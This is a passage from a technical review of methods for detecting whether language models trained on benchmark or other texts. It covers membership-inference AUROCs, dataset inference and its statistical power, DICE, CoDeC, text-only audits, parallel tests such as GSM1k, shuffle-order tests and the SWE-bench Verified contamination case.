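Filtering the held-out texts after a random split can make them differ from the training texts. Meeus and colleagues found that a bag-of-words classifier had AUROCs between 48 and 55 percent on seven parts of the Pile's original split. The stricter version of the MIMIR benchmark drops held-out texts if more than 20 percent of their seven-token runs appear in the training data. On that version, the AUROC rose to 73 percent for arXiv papers and 86 percent for code from GitHub, because the remaining held-out texts were unusual.

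Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* why even a mild filter is a problem if it treats training and held-out texts differently. Suppose a corpus contains two copies of a rare document. If both land in the training portion, removing duplicates there leaves one. If both land in the held-out portion, a filter that compares held-out texts only with the training portion leaves both. Developers can avoid this by removing duplicates from the whole corpus before splitting it, but outsiders can't do so once the model is trained.

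Meeus and colleagues discuss three alternatives for cases where no suitable random split exists:

- Planting artificial texts in the training data and keeping similar ones aside. In CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens, perplexity had an AUROC of 51 percent for texts planted 10 times and 59 percent for those planted 1,000 times. These texts were deliberately unusual, so the figures may not apply to ordinary writing.
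- Fine-tuning a model on randomly chosen texts. This is affordable, but the results may not carry over to pretraining.
- Comparing texts from just before and just after the end of the training data. For arXiv papers from February and March 2023, this reduced the blind AUROC from 69 to 53 percent.

The third method requires a known cutoff date and a source that publishes a great deal. A maths contest with 30 problems a year would not supply enough text. Even a one-month difference in publication date can matter. Das and colleagues found that papers from March were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", which was released in March, or a label used in submissions to a particular conference.

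### Using a checkpoint as the dividing line

Wang and colleagues found a way to get a random split from models whose developers never set one up. Developers usually shuffle the data before training, and some save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. At any checkpoint in the first pass through the data, the texts already used for training can serve as members and the texts still to come as non-members.

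The Pythia test used the checkpoint at step 97,000, shortly before the end of the first pass through the training data. It had 1,000 member texts sampled from any earlier step and 1,000 non-member texts sampled from the next 1,500 steps. The best blind classifiers, trained on separate samples, had AUROCs between 49 and 51 percent.

The likelihood tests did no better. On five Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, perplexity had an AUROC of 51 percent, zlib 50 and Min-k Prob between 49 and 50. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, all three tests had AUROCs between 49 and 51 percent. The standard error is about 1.3 points, so none of these results differs clearly from chance.

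This is good evidence that the tests rarely detect ordinary pretraining text after a single pass, but the result is an average over members from all of training up to the checkpoint. Texts the model saw shortly before the checkpoint may be easier to detect, as late texts were with LiRA. The method also needs public training data, saved checkpoints and the exact data order, so auditors can't use it on most commercial models.

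### What matching removes

Random splits and checkpoints make a high AUROC much better evidence that the model saw particular items. They are less useful for detecting in-distribution contamination, because they remove the shared gain along with the distribution shift.

Suppose that training on similar material makes one group of items easier to predict by g₁ and another by g₂. If b̄₁ and b̄₂ are the groups' average intrinsic predictabilities, and only the first group was in the training data, the average difference between their scores is

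(b̄₁ − b̄₂) + (g₁ − g₂) + s

The first two brackets together make up Δ. A random split makes both zero on average, but an auditor looking for in-distribution contamination needs g₁ − g₂.

To detect a shared gain within one model, the auditor has to compare the benchmark with questions that similar training material helped less. New questions in exactly the same style as GSM8K would benefit almost as much as the old ones, so the comparison would show little difference. Questions different enough not to benefit would probably also differ in intrinsic predictability, and the auditor can't separate that difference from the training gain using one model's scores.

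WikiMIA has the same ambiguity. Models may predict its older pages better partly because they trained on other texts about the same events. That would be a real effect of training, but not evidence that they trained on those pages. A blind baseline shows only that the two groups of texts differ, not why the model predicts one of them better. Rejecting every comparison that fails a blind check would also reject many that could reveal a shared gain.

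The auditor could compute the same difference under a closely matched clean model and subtract it, as Shihab and colleagues did in their SQuAD experiment. This would remove b̄₁ − b̄₂ and keep g₁ − g₂. The groups could then differ in style or date, as long as those differences changed the difficulty of the text by the same amount for both models.

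## Can weak scores on many items be combined into a verdict on a benchmark?

An auditor usually needs a verdict on a whole benchmark, not on each question. A likelihood test with an AUROC of 53 percent is almost useless for judging one item, but if exposure shifts most scores in the same direction, an average over many items can reveal the shift. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 53 percent of the time looks fair after ten tosses but not after 5,000. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes detecting such a shift across many items as "a different and much easier statistical problem" than recognising individual items.

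### Dataset inference, step by step

Dataset inference pools weak scores from many texts to judge whether a model was trained on the set as a whole. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) adapted it to language models. In one of their examples, a writer suspects that a developer trained a model on her published chapters. Those chapters are the suspect set, and her unpublished drafts, which the model can't have seen, are the reference set.

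1. The auditor splits both sets at random into a part A and a part B.
2. For every text in the A parts, the auditor computes 52 membership scores. These include perplexity, zlib and Min-k Prob, along with comparisons between the text and slightly altered copies of it.
3. A linear regression learns to predict 0 for suspect texts and 1 for reference texts from those scores. Scores that help to separate the two sets get large weights.
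4. The auditor applies the weights to the B parts, which gives one number per text, and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect texts have a lower average than the reference texts.

Suppose the averages are 0.47 and 0.53, the standard deviation is 0.5, and each B part has 1,000 texts. The standard error of the difference is 0.5 × √(2/1000), or about 0.022, so the difference of 0.06 is about 2.7 standard errors. If the two sets had the same true average, a difference at least this large in the expected direction would occur about four times in a thousand (a p-value of about 0.004). If the scores follow a bell curve, the same averages and standard deviation give an AUROC of only about 53 percent for individual texts.

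Using separate parts guards against chance differences. With 52 scores, the regression will nearly always find some combination that separates the A parts, even if the model was trained on neither set. Only a real difference between the sets should carry over to the B parts.

Maini and colleagues learned the weights from the data because no single score worked on every part of the Pile. For instance, comparisons with altered copies were necessary for Common Crawl web pages, but perplexity was more useful for another collection of web text.

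They repeated the procedure with ten random splits and combined the p-values with a strict rule, under which ten values of 0.01 become about 0.096. They reported exposure when the combined value was below 0.1. With 1,000 texts per set, the test correctly distinguished training text from held-out text in all 20 parts of the Pile. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. The test worked better on larger models and on models whose training data contained duplicates.

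To check for false alarms, they compared two random halves of the held-out text in each part of the Pile, and the test flagged none of them. This is a good sign, but random halves of one collection come from the same distribution, so the check does not show how the test behaves when the suspect and reference sets differ slightly, as chapters and rejected drafts probably would.

### How many items does a verdict need?

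Shihab and colleagues worked out how the power of such a test, meaning its chance of detecting real exposure, depends on the benchmark. Three quantities matter:

- α, the fraction of the benchmark's items that the model saw
- d, the separation between seen and unseen items (as before, the item-specific gain divided by the spread between items)
- m, the number of items the auditor scores.

If the model saw every item, the benchmark's average score would shift by d standard deviations. If it saw a fraction α, the shift is α × d. Chance also moves the average, but only by about 1/√m standard deviations. Dividing the shift by the chance variation gives

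signal = α × d × √m

A test that wrongly flags 5 percent of clean benchmarks needs a threshold 1.645 standard errors above the clean average. To exceed that threshold 80 percent of the time, the signal has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or about 2.486 in total. Solving for the number of items gives

m = ( 2.486 / (α × d) )²

The AUROC for MMLU questions inserted once in Hubble is 53 percent. The earlier bell-curve formula, AUROC = Φ(d/√2), gives a separation d of about 0.106.

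- If the model saw every item, m = (2.486 / 0.1064)² ≈ 546, so about 550 items are enough.
- If the model saw a fifth of them, m = (2.486 / (0.2 × 0.1064))² ≈ 13,650 items.

Cutting the exposed fraction to a fifth multiplies the required number of items by 25. The two halves of the GSM8K test set contain 1,314 problems in total. With a separation of 0.106, a test on all of them would reach 80 percent power only if the model had seen at least about 64 percent of the problems. HumanEval's 164 problems would be too few to reach that power even if the model had seen them all.

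The table uses Shihab and colleagues' calculations to show the smallest exposed fraction that a test can detect with 80 percent power. The AUROCs assume bell curves of equal width.

| Separation d | AUROC | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 53% | Not possible | Not possible | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 99.5% | 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 64% | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
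| 1.00 | 76% | 25% | 11% | 8% | 4% |

These figures assume that the auditor already knows the average score of unseen items. In practice the auditor has to estimate it from n₀ reference items, which adds noise. The effective number of items is then

m_eff = 1 / (1/m + 1/n₀)

With only 500 reference items, m_eff can never reach the 546 that the first example requires, however large the benchmark is. A shortage of items that the model certainly hasn't seen can therefore limit an audit as much as a small benchmark can.

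A better test can't fully overcome this limit. Shihab and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the power of any test based on the same scores. Suppose the separation is 0.106, the model saw a fifth of the items, and the auditor scores 1,000 of them. Comparing averages would detect the exposure about 17 percent of the time, and no other test based on those scores could detect it more than about 43 percent of the time. The bound is much looser in the earlier case of a few fully memorised items, where counting extreme scores can work far better than comparing averages.

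### Why the simple formula asks for too few items

Shihab and colleagues tested the formula on the nine random splits that had passed their checks. From each split, they built audits in which a fifth of the items came from the half the model had trained on.

The formula was supposed to give 80 percent power, but power was lower in all nine cases. In eight of them, it was between 61 and 74 percent. The formula's sample size was typically a little under 60 percent of the number of items the test needed. In the ninth case, the formula set the sample size at 22 items, and the test detected exposure only 1 percent of the time because the score chosen on the calibration items did not work on the rest.

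Shihab and colleagues suspect that the mismatch came from the bell-curve approximation, together with a test that was stricter than its nominal false alarm rate. The models had learned these texts well, so the formula predicted that only 14 to 72 items were needed, and the approximation is least reliable for small samples. It may work better for weaker signals that require hundreds of items. In their SQuAD injection runs, the formula predicted between 208 and 371 items, which was consistent with the number actually needed, though they measured that number only to within a factor of two.

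They replace the formula with a simulation. The auditor starts with items that the audited model is known to have seen or not seen, and records their scores. A program then samples from those scores to simulate many audits, each with the chosen fraction of seen items, and runs the real test on each one. It increases the number of items until a cautious estimate of the test's power reaches 80 percent. The program then checks that number on a second set of known items, and can raise it by half or double it if necessary. If no number is enough, the program doesn't recommend one.

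The simulation worked much better than the formula. In eight experiments, its recommended sample size was between 1 and 2 times the number of items needed, and the resulting power was between 78.5 and 92 percent. In the ninth, where the formula had failed almost completely, the simulation gave no recommendation. But it requires some items known to be in the audited model's training data and others known to be absent from it, and outsiders rarely have these for a commercial model.

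Even a well-planned test gives only a yes or a no, not the fraction of items the model saw. Shihab and colleagues also derived a lower bound on that fraction without assuming any particular distribution of scores. Certifying that a model had seen 10 or 20 percent of the items would require about 3,500 to 79,000 items in each group, and in their audits of 512 items the bound never rose above zero. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) estimated the fraction directly for image generators, with an average error below 10 percentage points for most models, but did not test language models.

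### Pooling also magnifies small differences between texts

A difference in style or topic accumulates in the same way as exposure. If Δ is the difference in predictability that would exist without any exposure, and σ is the spread between items, the signal becomes

signal = √m × ( α × d + Δ/σ )

Suppose the model saw none of the suspect items, but they are slightly plainer in style than the reference items, enough to produce an AUROC of 53 percent. With about 550 items and a known reference average, the test would raise a false alarm four times out of five, and with 5,000 items it would almost always raise one. An auditor who collects more items therefore needs a more closely matched reference set.

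Maini and colleagues showed how large such an effect can be on WikiMIA, whose groups differ in date. They replaced its older Wikipedia pages with pages from the Pile's held-out portion, so the Pythia models had trained on neither group. Min-k Prob still separated the held-out pages from the newer ones with an AUROC of about 70 percent.

Much smaller differences between the two groups of text can also produce false positives. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 blog posts by one author, shuffled them and fine-tuned a Pythia model on 450. They ran dataset inference on two groups of the remaining posts. The model had seen neither group, but the test reported exposure in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or less. A classifier that used only the text distinguished the two groups with AUROCs between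 52 and 59 percent.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the different topics of the posts. Treating passages from the same post as independent probably made it worse. If a post about an unusual subject is in the reference group, all 25 passages taken from it will be hard to predict, but the t-test counts them as 25 separate pieces of evidence. Shihab and colleagues' rule of counting clusters of related items would help. The rule matters for benchmarks too, since reading-comprehension items often share a passage.

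### Making a reference set artificially

Most authors and benchmark creators did not keep back a matching set of unpublished texts, so Zhao and colleagues generate one. They cut the suspect texts into snippets of at most 64 tokens and fine-tune a language model on some of them. The model then generates a new ending for each remaining snippet from its opening. The original endings form the suspect set and the generated endings the reference set. Both endings follow the same opening, which keeps their subject and style close. Paraphrases from GPT-4 worked badly as a reference set because a classifier could tell them from the originals with an AUROC of 99 percent.

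Generated text still differs a little from human text, so a second step tries to separate this difference from exposure. One classifier learns to distinguish original from generated endings using the text alone. Another also uses the audited model's membership scores. If the model was not trained on the originals, its scores should not help the second classifier. The test therefore reports exposure only if the second classifier is significantly better than the first.

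Adding the membership scores raised the AUROC from 53.6 to 59.1 percent for arXiv papers that Pythia-1B had trained on, but only from 53.1 to 53.3 percent for papers it had not. At a p-value threshold of 0.05, the test gave the right answer for both seen and unseen text in all 16 parts of the Pile that Zhao and colleagues tried. However, four of the 16 unseen sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so the test would have wrongly flagged them at the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used.

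The method needs enough text to train a convincing generator. A large part of the Pile easily provides that, but a benchmark with a thousand short questions may not.

### Tests on 25 models

Zarzecki and colleagues tested dataset inference, its version with synthetic references, and a context-based test called CoDeC on 25 models in more realistic audits. Of 335 evaluations, 201 (60 percent) were correct. The table totals their results by method. They did not run the synthetic-reference version on the medical and Polish models.

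| Models and data | Dataset inference | Synthetic references | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four parts of the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Olmo 2, three benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models, two benchmarks | 18 of 28 | – | 11 of 28 |
| Polish models, three datasets | 47 of 66 | – | 35 of 66 |
| Total | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

Dataset inference did best on the Pile, where the researchers had a matched unseen set. It never flagged held-out text as training data, and it missed training text only on Common Crawl pages, where it did so for all four model sizes.

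The Olmo 2 audits used benchmarks' own training and test portions, which may differ. Dataset inference correctly flagged GSM8K's training problems for all three model sizes. It also flagged the training portions of MMLU and DROP every time, although Olmo 2's developers had not included them in training. A rule that never reported contamination would have been right in 15 of the 18 cases, three more than dataset inference. Differences between the portions are a likely cause of the false alarms, but copies of the questions in web data could have contributed.

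The Polish models provide clearer evidence that mismatched portions cause false alarms. Dataset inference flagged the training portion of an alignment dataset for all five base models, which had not yet trained on it. The result was just as significant for the later versions. An auditor who saw only a later version could not have known that the difference existed before alignment training.

The test flagged none of the medical benchmarks' test portions, but it also detected only 4 of the 14 cases in which a medical model had trained on a training portion, so a negative result is weak evidence too. Zarzecki and colleagues infer that Google's Gemma 3 models probably did not train on GSM8K's training problems, because dataset inference flagged the other commercial model families but not Gemma. That is plausible, but the evidence is not strong, because the test often missed training data elsewhere.

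The synthetic version failed on the Pile when the researchers limited it to 2,000 documents from each part, about the size of a benchmark. It missed all 16 cases of training data and wrongly flagged the held-out Hacker News text for every model. With so little text, the generator wrote endings that a classifier could tell from the real ones with AUROCs between 79 and 90 percent, and this difference outweighed any effect of exposure. Its 13 correct answers on Olmo 2 are weak evidence that it can detect training data, since 12 were for data the model had not trained on. It detected GSM8K's training problems for only one of the three model sizes.

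Zarzecki and colleagues then repeated the Pile audits with synthetic texts from Zhao and colleagues' generator, which was trained on nearly all of each part of the Pile. The text-only AUROCs fell to between 51 and 57 percent, and the number of correct answers rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. In all nine remaining errors, the test missed training data, mostly from Common Crawl and Stack Exchange. Zhao and colleagues had detected training data from both, so differences in how the two teams implemented the test also seem to matter.

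### Gains that the reference items share

Pooling can help with in-distribution contamination when a paraphrase in the training data makes the original item slightly easier to predict than other items of its kind. In the earlier illustration, the paraphrase about the baker gave an AUROC of 57 percent, a separation of about 0.25. If the model had trained on a similar paraphrase of every item, the formula suggests that about 100 items would be enough, given a known average for unseen items, though the experiments above suggest allowing for considerably more.

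Training on other items of the same kind, however, also makes the reference items easier to predict. This shared gain cancels before the scores are pooled, as it does when comparing single items, and leaves an average difference of α × s, where s is the item-specific gain. Pooling multiplies the signal by the square root of the number of items, so if s is zero, the signal stays at zero however many items are pooled.

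Synthetic references do not avoid this. The generator learns the benchmark's style, so a model trained on similar problems would probably predict the synthetic endings more easily too. Learned weights do not help either, since they can only combine differences that exist between the two sets.

In Tu and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, training on the paraphrases raised accuracy about equally on both halves of the test set. If the likelihoods of both halves had also risen equally, an auditor who used one half as the reference for the other would find no difference, even with 657,000 problems in each half instead of 657.

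## What other evidence can reveal in-distribution contamination?

If the benchmark and reference items received the same gain, comparing them won't reveal it. An auditor has to compare something else, such as two models, the same item with and without an example beside it, or an old test and a new one. Some of these methods have reported AUROCs above 95 percent, but they measure different things from the likelihood tests and from one another.

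### Hidden states in a contaminated and a clean model

Tu and colleagues built their detector, DICE, to find the contamination that the likelihood tests had missed in their GSM8K experiment. DICE uses a model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next (4,096 numbers per token in LLaMA2-7B).

1. The tester gives a benchmark item to a contaminated and a clean model and records the hidden state of the item's last token at every layer. After doing this for many items, the tester picks the layer where the two models most often differ most. In Tu and colleagues' three test cases, this layer was close to the end of the network.
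2. A small neural network learns to classify the hidden states from that layer, with the label 1 if they came from the contaminated model and 0 if they came from the clean one. Its output for a new item is the contamination score.

Tu and colleagues trained this classifier on GSM-i problems and ran it on the same GSM8K sets as the likelihood tests. The AUROCs were between 99.9 and 100 percent for the model trained on GSM-i, and between 99.4 and 99.6 for the model trained on paraphrases.

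The labels identify models rather than items. For the model trained on GSM-i, the classifier was tested on the same two models that had supplied its training labels. It could have scored 100 percent by using any difference between them to recognise which model had produced a hidden state. Any two fine-tuning runs leave some differences in the weights, and the first step picks the layer where the differences are largest.

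The model trained on paraphrases is a better test because the classifier had not encountered it before. Its hidden states evidently resembled those of the model trained on GSM-i more than those of the clean model. But both contaminated models had also trained on a small set of short maths problems, and the clean model had not. A control model trained on OpenOrca plus a few hundred repeated questions about law would show whether the classifier detects GSM8K material or just any narrow fine-tuning. Using hundreds of test problems does not help here, because the results still come from only three models.

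Tu and colleagues ran one comparison within a single model, which was fine-tuned on GSM-i but not on MATH. The classifier's scores separated GSM8K problems from MATH problems with an AUROC of 92 percent, so the score depends on the item as well as the model. However, MATH problems are full of formulas, while GSM8K consists of short word problems, so hidden states from a clean model might separate them too. Comparing GSM8K with SVAMP or MAWPS, which also consist of short word problems, would be a harder test.

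Across eleven models, five of which other organisations had fine-tuned, the average DICE score also explained between 61 and 75 percent of the variation in accuracy on four benchmarks. Tu and colleagues present this as a way to predict accuracy without running a benchmark. It is a problem for auditors because the relationship also held on tasks outside GSM8K's distribution, so a model might get a high contamination score just because it is good at maths.

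### The effect of an example from the same dataset

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoDeC, a method that needs only token probabilities and no second model. It computes each item's mean log-probability twice, once for the item alone and once with another item from the same dataset placed before it. The contamination score is the percentage of items whose mean log-probability falls when the other item is added.

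Suppose an item's mean log-probability rises from −1.00 to −0.90 when the model reads another item first. The added context helped, so the item doesn't count towards the score. An item whose mean log-probability falls from −0.60 to −0.65 does count. If this happens for 30 of a dataset's 100 items, its score is 30 percent.

The idea is that an example teaches a model something about the dataset's format, vocabulary and style if the model hasn't trained on similar material. A model that has trained on it has less to learn, and the example may interfere with what it has memorised. Each item serves as its own control for difficulty, and the score depends on how much the model can still learn from similar text, so a gain shared across items need not cancel out.

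Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models whose training data is public. It separated datasets used in training from unseen ones with an AUROC of 99.9 percent, against 75.7 for loss, 78.5 for Min-k Prob and 89.6 for zlib. These AUROCs measure how well each method separates whole datasets, so they are not comparable with the item-level figures for likelihood tests. The unseen datasets, which included new benchmarks, recent news and a system log from the researchers' own computer, also came from different sources and later dates than the training data.

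Two of their results suggest that CoDeC responds largely to familiarity with a kind of text:

- After they fine-tuned a Pythia model on MMLU questions, its score was also high on MMLU questions it had not seen. A high score therefore can't tell an auditor which split of a benchmark the model trained on.
- In OLMo 7B, scores for the training datasets were close to their final values after 10,000 steps, about 2 percent of the full training run. If the data was well shuffled, the model had not yet seen most of the texts being scored.

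Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not indicate strict membership and that closely related or synthetic data can raise it. That sensitivity is an advantage for someone looking for in-distribution contamination.

Their results for Qwen 2.5 are harder to interpret. Its developers trained it on GSM8K's training problems but removed those that overlapped heavily with the test problems. The instruction-tuned version with 1.5 billion parameters had a CoDeC score of 100 percent on the training problems and 27 percent on the test problems. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80 as a warning sign and scores below 60 as no evidence of contamination. They take the Qwen results as confirmation that CoDeC works, since the scores reflect the developers' precautions. But under Tu and colleagues' definition, training on GSM8K's training problems is in-distribution contamination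 of the test set, and a score of 27 would not reveal it.

The score also depends on model size. On the same GSM8K training problems, it falls from 99 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter base model to 45 percent for the 72-billion-parameter one. If the larger model also trained on those problems, as the developers' account suggests, its low score is a false negative. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that large models rely less on memorised patterns.

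Scores can also be too high. Very varied unseen datasets can reach 60 percent, because seeing one item does little to help predict the next. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62 percent on AIME 2025, a maths contest held after the model's release. GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99 percent on everything, apparently because it kept predicting the end of the text and the start of a chat. Zawalski and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset and looking for outliers. When Zarzecki and colleagues applied CoDeC in more realistic audits, it was right in only about half of them.

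### Working from generated text alone

Many commercial services don't provide token probabilities. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea behind CoDeC to models that return only text. The auditor gives the model the beginning of a document and checks whether the next token it produces matches the real one. The auditor then repeats the request with extracts from three similar documents placed in front. The extracts can turn a right token wrong or a wrong token right, and the score is the share of these changes that go from right to wrong.

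In one patent text from the Pile, the added extracts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, for a score of 85 percent. In a patent from 2025, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1, for a score of 9 percent.

Checking every token would take many requests, and only about a tenth of the predictions change. Lau and colleagues therefore check up to 16 positions per document, where the correct token completes a run of words that also appears in the extracts. For instance, if the document and an extract both contain "are left", the position of "left" is a good one to check. An audit of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 requests.

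On 11 open models, the method separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUROC of 95.2 percent. All the unseen datasets were newer than the models' training data, so this comparison has the same weakness as WikiMIA. A classifier that used only the text reached 71.8 percent.

Lau and colleagues then removed the link between exposure and date. They took 16 text collections newer than the Pile, randomly chose which to include, and fine-tuned 14 models on several of these selections. The table shows the dataset-level AUROCs in percent.

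| Method | Unseen data of later date | Exposure chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues' method | 95.2 | 85.8 |
| CoDeC | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| Loss | 58.5 | 84.9 |
| Min-k Prob | 59.9 | 87.9 |
| Zlib | 75.9 | 55.0 |

With random exposure, the new method still works, but only about as well as loss and slightly worse than Min-k Prob. Loss and Min-k Prob probably improved because the models had just trained on collections of at most 600 documents each, which leaves a much stronger trace than pretraining. Zlib still fell almost to chance. Lau and colleagues suggest that part of Zlib's earlier success came from differences between the collections.

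Another experiment by Lau and colleagues shows more directly that their score responds to exposure. When they fine-tuned a small Pythia model on either GSM8K or MBPP alone, the score separated the two sets with an AUROC of about 95 percent. When they fine-tuned it on neither set or on both, the AUROCs were only 51 and 53 percent, even though a text classifier can separate the sets perfectly.

The random experiment either included a whole collection in the fine-tuning data or left it out, so the results don't show whether the method could tell the seen half of a benchmark from the unseen half. Lau and colleagues do not aim to make that distinction. They define contamination as similarity between a dataset and the training data.

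The method is much less reliable for single documents, where its AUROC was 78 percent on the open models. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) compared several older text-only tests on individual passages. In one, the model fills in a missing name, and in another it picks the original passage from among paraphrases. All had AUROCs of about 50 percent on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The labels may partly explain these results. The Wikipedia "non-members" were 2025 versions of articles whose 2020 versions served as members, so a model could have seen much of the text in both groups.

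Lau and colleagues also tried their audit on five commercial or very large models, with disappointing results. Two Claude models mostly replied like chat assistants instead of continuing the text. Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models continued it, but their scores on likely training data were close to those on texts from 2026. Strong models predict so many tokens correctly without the added extracts that the extracts change very few outcomes, so the score depends on a handful of tokens.

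### Comparing an old test with a new one

An auditor who mainly cares about inflated scores can measure them directly. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 school maths problems that people wrote without the help of language models. The team tried to match it to GSM8K on features such as the number of steps and how often people solved the problems. A model that does much better on GSM8K than on GSM1k has probably gained something from the older problems that doesn't carry over to new ones. Several model families showed such a gap, while the strongest models of the time showed little or none.

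This approach needs only the model's answers. The two tests must be equally hard to solve, though they don't have to be equally easy to predict, as a perplexity comparison would require. If a clean model scores 5 points lower on the new problems because they are harder, its benchmark score will look inflated by 5 points. Chance can also produce a gap. With 1,200 problems in each set and an accuracy of about 70 percent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, so a gap of 3 points is weak evidence of contamination.

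*ConStat*, by Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), compares a model's scores on the suspect benchmark and a second test, and uses other models to correct for the difference in difficulty. It fits a curve to many reference models' scores on the two tests. Suppose models that score 70 percent on the second test usually score 73 on the suspect benchmark. If the audited model scores 70 on the second test and 80 on the suspect benchmark, its estimated inflation is 7 points, not 10. The estimate will be too low if the reference models are contaminated as well.

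Such a comparison can miss contamination when the second test closely resembles the benchmark. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, GSM-ii can serve as the second test. After training on five exact copies of GSM-i, the model scored nearly 80 points lower on GSM-ii than on GSM-i, which makes the contamination obvious. But training on five copies of the paraphrases raised accuracy about equally on both halves, so comparing them would have shown no inflation.

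The second test can reveal a shared gain only if it covers the same skill in a different style. The model trained on the paraphrases made a large gain on GSM-ii but did slightly worse than the clean model on the other maths benchmarks. This is clear evidence that it had specialised in GSM8K-style problems. The comparison doesn't show how this happened, because open training on GSM8K's own training problems could produce the same pattern.

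### The order of the items

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares the probabilities a model assigns to the same items in different orders, rather than to different items. Benchmarks usually circulate as files with the items in a fixed order. If that order is random, a model that never saw the file should not systematically assign it a higher probability than other orders, but a model that memorised part of the file may, because it can predict which item comes next.

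The simplest version of the test joins all the items into one long text, computes its log-likelihood, and repeats this for m random shuffles. The p-value is

p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles is more probable than the published order, p is 0.01. In the main version of their test, Oren and colleagues split the benchmark into about 50 blocks and shuffle the items within each. They then use a t-test to check whether, across the blocks, the published order is more probable than the average shuffle. This gives very small p-values without billions of shuffles.

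Both sides of the comparison contain the same items, so difficulty cancels out and the test needs no reference set. The test also limits the rate of false alarms, provided the published order is random. To check its sensitivity, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text with benchmark files inserted. The test detected every file inserted ten or more times, with p-values below one in ten billion, but none of the files inserted only once. In their conference slides, they put the detection rate at about 50 percent for two to four copies.

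The test can't detect the usual kind of in-distribution contamination. Training on other word problems makes GSM8K's items easier to predict in every order, so the gain cancels when the test compares orders. The test can also miss exact copies if someone shuffled the file before training or scattered its items among other texts. Fine-tuning normally treats each question as a separate example, so the model never sees one item follow another.

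The benchmark must also have been published in random order, and many were not. When Oren and colleagues tried the test on MMLU, it flagged 14 of the 57 files for GPT-2 or a biomedical model, neither of which could have trained on them. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, applied the test to several models with about 7 billion parameters and flagged the multilingual benchmarks PAWS-X, XCOPA, XQuAD and XRiSAWOZ for three of them. XQuAD is a doubtful case because it groups questions about the same paragraph, and a model that never trained on it may also assign a higher probability to the grouped order than to a shuffled one.

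### Reproducing the benchmark's text

The most direct evidence of exposure is a model's ability to recite details it could not have worked out. OpenAI used such evidence in February 2026 when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model has to fix each bug, and hidden tests check the fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that suspicion of contamination arose after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the hidden tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the task description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning and identified roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

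OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's description, official fix and tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini, given only a task's ID, reproduced the corrected line of code and its position in the file.

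This is strong evidence of exposure, but it doesn't always identify the source. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a code comment that one fix had deleted. The comment was in the project's public code before the fix, so the model could have learned it there without seeing the benchmark. OpenAI also doesn't state how many tasks each model could reproduce, or how many points exposure added to its score.

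Failure to recite a benchmark is much weaker evidence that a model is uncontaminated than recitation is that it is contaminated. A model can improve by training on rewritten tasks without being able to repeat the original text, so recitation tests would miss most in-distribution contamination. Tasks that are almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone are useful here, because solving one suggests that the model knew something the description left out, even if it can't quote the source.

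OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones. A drop in score from one benchmark to the other could therefore reflect faulty tasks as easily as contamination.

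### Choosing a method

When developers publish their training data, the most direct check is to search it for semantic duplicates, as Spiesberger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. The table compares this approach with methods that examine the model instead.

| Method | Access needed | Question it answers | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | Hidden states, plus a clean and a contaminated version of the model | Does the model resemble one that trained on this benchmark or similar items? | Other differences between fine-tuning runs, and general skill |
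| CoDeC | Token probabilities | Is the model already familiar with this kind of text? | Model size and how varied the dataset is |
| Lau and colleagues' audit | Generated text that continues a chosen opening | Is the model already familiar with this kind of text? | Differences in date and source, and too few changed predictions in strong models |
| New parallel test, such as GSM1k | Answers | Does the model do better on the old items than on new ones of the same kind? | Unequal difficulty |
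| ConStat | Answers from the model and from reference models | Is the score higher than results on another test would predict? | Legitimate specialisation, and contaminated reference models |
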